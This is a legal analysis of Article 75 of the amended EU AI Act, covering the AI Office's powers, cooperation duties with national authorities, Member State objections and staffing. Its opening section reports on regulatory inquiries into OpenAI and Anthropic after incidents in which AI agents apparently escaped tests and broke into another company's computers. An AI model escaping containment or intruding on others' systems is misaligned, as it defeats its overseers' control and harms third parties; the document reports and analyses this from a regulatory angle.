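The requests appear to rest on the powers over models rather than on Article 75a. The August letters went to model providers, and those with the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. When describing the available sanctions in September, a Commission spokesperson spoke of restricting, withdrawing or recalling "AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). However, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which resembles the wording of Article 75a(3).

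Article 75 would also have been a poor fit. An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model could count as a system under point (a), but neither the prohibitions nor the transparency duties deal with an agent that breaks into another company's computers. Article 55 deals directly with this kind of risk.

A company can ignore a simple request under Article 75a without risking a fine. If the AI Office uses its powers over models instead, "refusing an information request" is punishable in itself, as a Sidley Austin lawyer told The Next Web.

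#### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this puts the incidents beyond the Act's reach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

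Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better, because the article has no exception for escapes. It does have an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and an unplanned break-in is hard to describe that way.

The Commission has a narrower argument that avoids much of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in the EU and must keep assessing their risks, so the AI Office can reasonably ask whether an escape in the laboratory reveals a weakness in the models on sale or in the company's safety practices. Its later questions fit this approach. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made to their safety practices.

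The dispute also matters for Article 75, because Article 2(8) covers systems as well as models. If Scannell is right, the AI Office could not use its Article 75 powers over a company's unreleased agent, even if the agent caused damage outside the laboratory.

#### Where the cases stand

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It has not announced that it found either company broke the law. These steps all appear to concern models, so they have not yet tested the inspections, commitments and fines in Articles 75a to 75d.

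## What national authorities keep, and the dispute over central supervision

National authorities still have a role in the AI Office's cases, and the AI Office has a role in some of theirs. Article 75 sets up several ways for them to pass cases and information to each other. The table is based on the European Commission's consolidated text.

| Paragraph | Trigger | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
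| 1a | A serious incident involves a high-risk system under the AI Office | Normally 15 days for the provider to report; the AI Office then informs the national authority "promptly" | The authority where the provider or its legal representative is based receives the relevant information |
| 1b | The AI Office needs help, for example with an inspection | None | National authorities must assist |
| 1d | The AI Office plans to ban, restrict, withdraw or recall a system | Before the decision | The AI Office notifies the authority for the market concerned |
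| 2 | A national authority has sufficient reason to think that a general-purpose system with a high-risk use breaks the Act | None | Joint evaluation with the AI Office |
| 2a | A national authority has good reason to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises | Four months | The AI Office states whether it will use its powers |
| 3 | A national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without facts about the model | 30 days | The AI Office supplies what it considers relevant |

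Like paragraphs 2 and 3, paragraph 1a will matter little before the high-risk rules apply. National authorities can already use paragraph 2a.

### What is left of joint evaluations

A model maker's own chatbot used to be the obvious candidate for a joint evaluation. The AI Office alone now supervises such chatbots, so paragraph 2 applies to fewer systems even though its text is unchanged.

Paragraph 2 is still useful when a system runs on another company's model. Suppose a Polish company licenses a large developer's model and sells a general office assistant built on it, which some employers use to sort job applications. The Polish authority supervises the assistant, and the AI Office supervises the model. If the Polish authority has sufficient reason to think the assistant breaks the Act, the two must evaluate it together. Paragraph 2 has no rule for disagreements between them. Presumably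 the Polish authority decides, because it has the power over the assistant.

Read literally, paragraph 2 also covers the model maker's own chatbot, since it sets no condition on who built the model. But that reading would let national authorities regain power over the chatbot that paragraph 1 had removed. The duty in paragraph 2 falls on "the relevant market surveillance authorities", and an authority with no power over the chatbot's provider is probably not a relevant one, so it would have to use paragraph 2a instead.

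Austria raised a harder problem in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' written comments from February. Austria argued that a system is high-risk because of its specific intended purpose, which a general-purpose system doesn't have. It made this argument against paragraph 1, where it fails because a recruitment tool can run on its maker's own general-purpose model and still have a specific purpose. The argument is stronger against paragraph 2, because an employer that gives the Polish assistant a high-risk purpose may itself become the provider under Article 25 of the Act. The Polish company might then owe none of the high-risk duties, and the joint evaluation would cover little beyond transparency and the prohibitions.

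### Asking the AI Office to act

Suppose Belgian users complain to their national authority that a model maker's companion chatbot claims to be human. The authority cannot open its own case against the company, but under paragraph 2a it can send the AI Office a reasoned request through Belgium's single point of contact. The request names the company, describes the facts and any harm, and identifies the provisions at issue.

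If the request arrives on 1 March, the AI Office has until 1 July to tell the Belgian authority whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. The deadline covers only this reply, and the investigation itself could take years. Meanwhile, the AI Office must report major developments, such as the opening of proceedings, a fine or a withdrawal from the market (Recital 34, Official Journal text on EUR-Lex). If the AI Office declines to act, the Belgian authority cannot take over the case. Belgium might try to challenge the refusal before the Court of Justice under general EU law, but Article 75 provides no appeal.

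Paragraph 2a contains a harmless drafting error. It requires national authorities to assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a", but that paragraph is about incident reports, and the duty to assist is in paragraph 1b. The duty was in paragraph 1a in the Council's February draft, so the drafters probably renumbered the paragraphs and forgot to update the reference.

The other fault is an overlap that could cause real trouble. Article 75a(2) also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to assess a matter, but it requires only "reason to suspect" a breach, whereas paragraph 2a requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons". Article 75a(2) doesn't mention a single point of contact, required contents or a deadline. The two provisions are consistent if Article 75a(2) is for tips and paragraph 2a is for prepared cases. But the AI Office could treat a poorly supported request under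 paragraph 2a as a tip and never answer it. An authority that wants an answer within four months should cite paragraph 2a and use the single point of contact.

### A recruitment tool with missing documents

Paragraph 3 covers the opposite situation, in which the national authority is responsible for the case but lacks information. Suppose a start-up in Lyon launches a recruitment tool in 2028, built on a large developer's model. Rejected applicants complain that it gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names. The French authority supervises the start-up and asks for its documentation. The start-up has tested its own software, but it doesn't know how the developer tested the model for bias, and the developer will not tell it.

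The French authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information. In practice, it would probably press the start-up, write directly to the developer and keep a record of both. If these efforts fail, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office can use its powers over models to make the developer produce the test results, and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The French authority then decides whether the recruitment tool complies.

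Thirty days is a short time if the AI Office doesn't already hold the documents and the developer resists. The AI Office also decides what is relevant, although the French authority knows the case better. The French authority must keep what it receives confidential, so the start-up could face a finding based partly on evidence it isn't allowed to see in full.

The request may also reveal a separate breach. Article 53 generally requires model providers to give companies that build on their models the information those companies need to understand the model and meet their own duties. If the developer withheld such information from the start-up, the AI Office could take action against the developer for breaching Article 53.

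Paragraph 3 applies only to high-risk systems, so an authority cannot use it when investigating an ordinary chatbot built on someone else's model, even if the chatbot's maker knows little about that model.

### Incidents, inspections and bans

Paragraph 1a changes where incident reports go. Under Article 73, providers normally report to the authority where the incident happened. For systems under the AI Office, they report to the AI Office, which informs the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Dublin sells a recruitment tool that discriminates against applicants in Lisbon, the AI Office informs the Irish authority, but paragraph 1a does not guarantee that the Portuguese authority will find out. Portugal asked in February how the Council's draft would deal with incidents that needed a national response, and the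 final text does not really resolve this.

National authorities must also help the AI Office with its investigations. They receive copies of its information requests to companies in their territory and advance notice of its inspections. The AI Office can ask them to carry out an inspection on its behalf and, if they agree, borrow their experts. Sweden wanted authorities to have a right to refuse requests that would seriously disrupt their own work, as the Market Surveillance Regulation allows between national authorities, but paragraph 1b does not include one.

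When the AI Office notifies a national authority that it plans to ban or withdraw a system, it does not need the authority's consent or have to wait for a reply. The Office must consult national authorities on enforcement "where appropriate". The verb in the February draft was "may", and Austria proposed the stronger one.

### Assessment before sale

Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. Notified bodies, the testing organisations that Member States designate, normally carry out this assessment. Paragraph 1e makes the AI Office responsible for it when the Office supervises the system. According to recital 35, the aim is to let such systems reach the EU market.

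The paragraph has a narrow scope for now, because biometric systems (remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition) are the only Annex III uses that can need an outside assessment. A provider that sells an emotion-recognition product built on its own model would apply to the Commission, which would pass the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly.

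The February draft would have allowed the Commission to do the testing itself. Spain objected that an authority could not supervise a product independently after approving it for sale. The final text requires the Commission to use notified bodies, which meets most of this objection. However, the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and paragraph 1e does not include the rule Spain also requested against favouring particular bodies.

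### The case for one supervisor

The main argument for central supervision is that the same product should not be subject to 27 interpretations of the same law. The legislators cited coherence and the systems' "reach and impacts" in recital 31. The number of national bodies makes the worry plausible. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, warns that so many authorities could fragment enforcement.

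Article 75 provides only part of this. The AI Office will decide what the transparency duties mean for ChatGPT, while national authorities decide what they mean for a rival chatbot built on a licensed model. More than one team is involved even inside the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises work by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who wants the AI Office and the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act to connect their risk assessments.

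Expertise is a stronger argument for central supervision, because a national authority would have to learn much of what the AI Office already knows about the model. Germany, one of the more sceptical governments, supported central supervision of AI in very large platforms and of most systems from providers of the most advanced models. It also recognised that the change could relieve national authorities. Poland acknowledged the technical and organisational advantages too. The European Parliament (2026) accepted the principle when it adopted the final text in June.

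Many Member States have also been late in designating their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and the European Commission warned that it could take those that missed it to court through infringement proceedings. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. As of 17 June 2026, nine Member States had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees notified bodies, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Twelve had done so only in part, and six had designated neither.

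*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes more burdensome compliance partly to late national frameworks (recital 2). Such delays are a reason for temporary help from Brussels, but Article 75 makes the transfer permanent. They also weaken the channels meant to compensate national authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's official list had only eight single points of contact, according to European Parliament researchers cited by Shadow AI Watch. A country without one cannot properly use paragraph 2a, though its authority could still send a tip under Article 75a(2).

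### What happens if the AI Office does nothing

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed that supervision "would benefit from centralising competencies at the EU level". However, they doubted that a duty to cooperate would let national authorities start a case if the AI Office had not acted or did not want to. The Netherlands made the same point in February and called the result a regulatory gap. Slovakia wanted national authorities to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the AI Office to ask.

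Paragraph 2a gives Slovakia what it asked for but only partly addresses the Dutch concern. The AI Office has to explain a refusal, which makes it harder for the Office to quietly ignore a request, but a refusal still ends the matter for the national authority.

Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, proposed instead that, for platforms, the AI Office step in only if the authority in the company's home country had not acted. Estonia wanted to limit the AI Office to cross-border cases. The legislators adopted neither proposal. Either would have left national authorities in charge of more cases, but without the single interpretation that the Commission wanted.

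The joint opinion also made three more specific requests about the AI Office's role, with mixed results:

- **The types of model that trigger exclusive competence** should be clearly defined. The final text still covers every general-purpose model whose maker also builds the system.
- **The exclusion of EU institutions' systems** should be in the article itself. It is still only in a recital.
- **Data protection authorities** should take part in the AI Office's sandbox. The amended Articles 57 and 58 provide for this.

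### Local knowledge and arbitrary boundaries

The Netherlands feared that the AI Office would lack expertise in particular fields and might inspect government premises. Poland worried that access to public bodies' AI systems could expose the personal data of millions of people. To address these concerns, paragraph 1c requires the relevant national authority to assist whenever the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, but it doesn't give the national authority a veto.

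The exceptions for critical infrastructure, justice and some financial and police systems also address part of this objection. The Netherlands had asked for more, including that national authorities keep their powers over systems that assess claims for public benefits. If a model maker sells such a system built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the model maker.

More fundamentally, Germany argued that the choice of supervisor would depend on who developed the model, regardless of how risky the system was. Two recruitment tools could treat applicants identically and still have different supervisors because only one maker trained its own model. The final text does not address this. The difference will be hard to explain to a rejected applicant, though it is not wholly arbitrary, since the AI Office already knows one of the two models' makers from its other work.

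The boundary could also move a long way without an amendment to the law, and two opposite market trends could each move it towards the AI Office. The Netherlands expected small organisations to find it easier to build general-purpose models, which would bring more of their systems under the Office. Article 75 has no minimum size, so a university that trained a general-purpose model and released a chatbot built on it would come under the Office too. Poland expected a few model makers to dominate the market, and feared that this would shift most AI supervision to Brussels.

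### A political enforcer

Austria wanted an authority independent of political functions to supervise systems for policing, borders and the courts, and argued that an EU authority could not meet that condition. It also wanted national authorities to enforce the Act's prohibitions, because they protect fundamental rights. The legislators gave the AI Office the power to enforce the prohibitions for every system it supervises.

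Austria also proposed applying Article 70, which requires national authorities to be independent, impartial and properly resourced, to the AI Office. The final text adopts the part about resources but omits the requirements of independence and impartiality. Court review and the duty to publish decisions work reasonably well against an overzealous enforcer, but are much less effective if commissioners prefer to avoid a case for political reasons.

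The worry is plausible. According to Uuk's summary of a September 2026 New York Times article, the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage. The article concerned policy in general and is not evidence that politics has influenced any case under Article 75. National authorities can also face political pressure, particularly if their country depends on the companies they supervise.

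### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Austria and Poland asked for adequate resources, which the new Article 64(3) requires. But those resources are subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the article doesn't guarantee a particular number of posts. In recital 29, the legislators asked for enough permanent staff with technical expertise to enforce the Act "within reasonable timeframes".

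The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for that unit, which evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them. That leaves roughly 30 to 35 in the compliance unit, which probably handles much of the work on AI systems under Article 75.

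Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 staff. A European Commission (2026) recruitment notice lists about 40 expected openings in the two units during 2027, for technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The two figures may largely cover the same posts. The 2027 openings are contract posts, which is not what recital 29 called for.

Outside critics think the AI Office needs far more resources. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls it significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.
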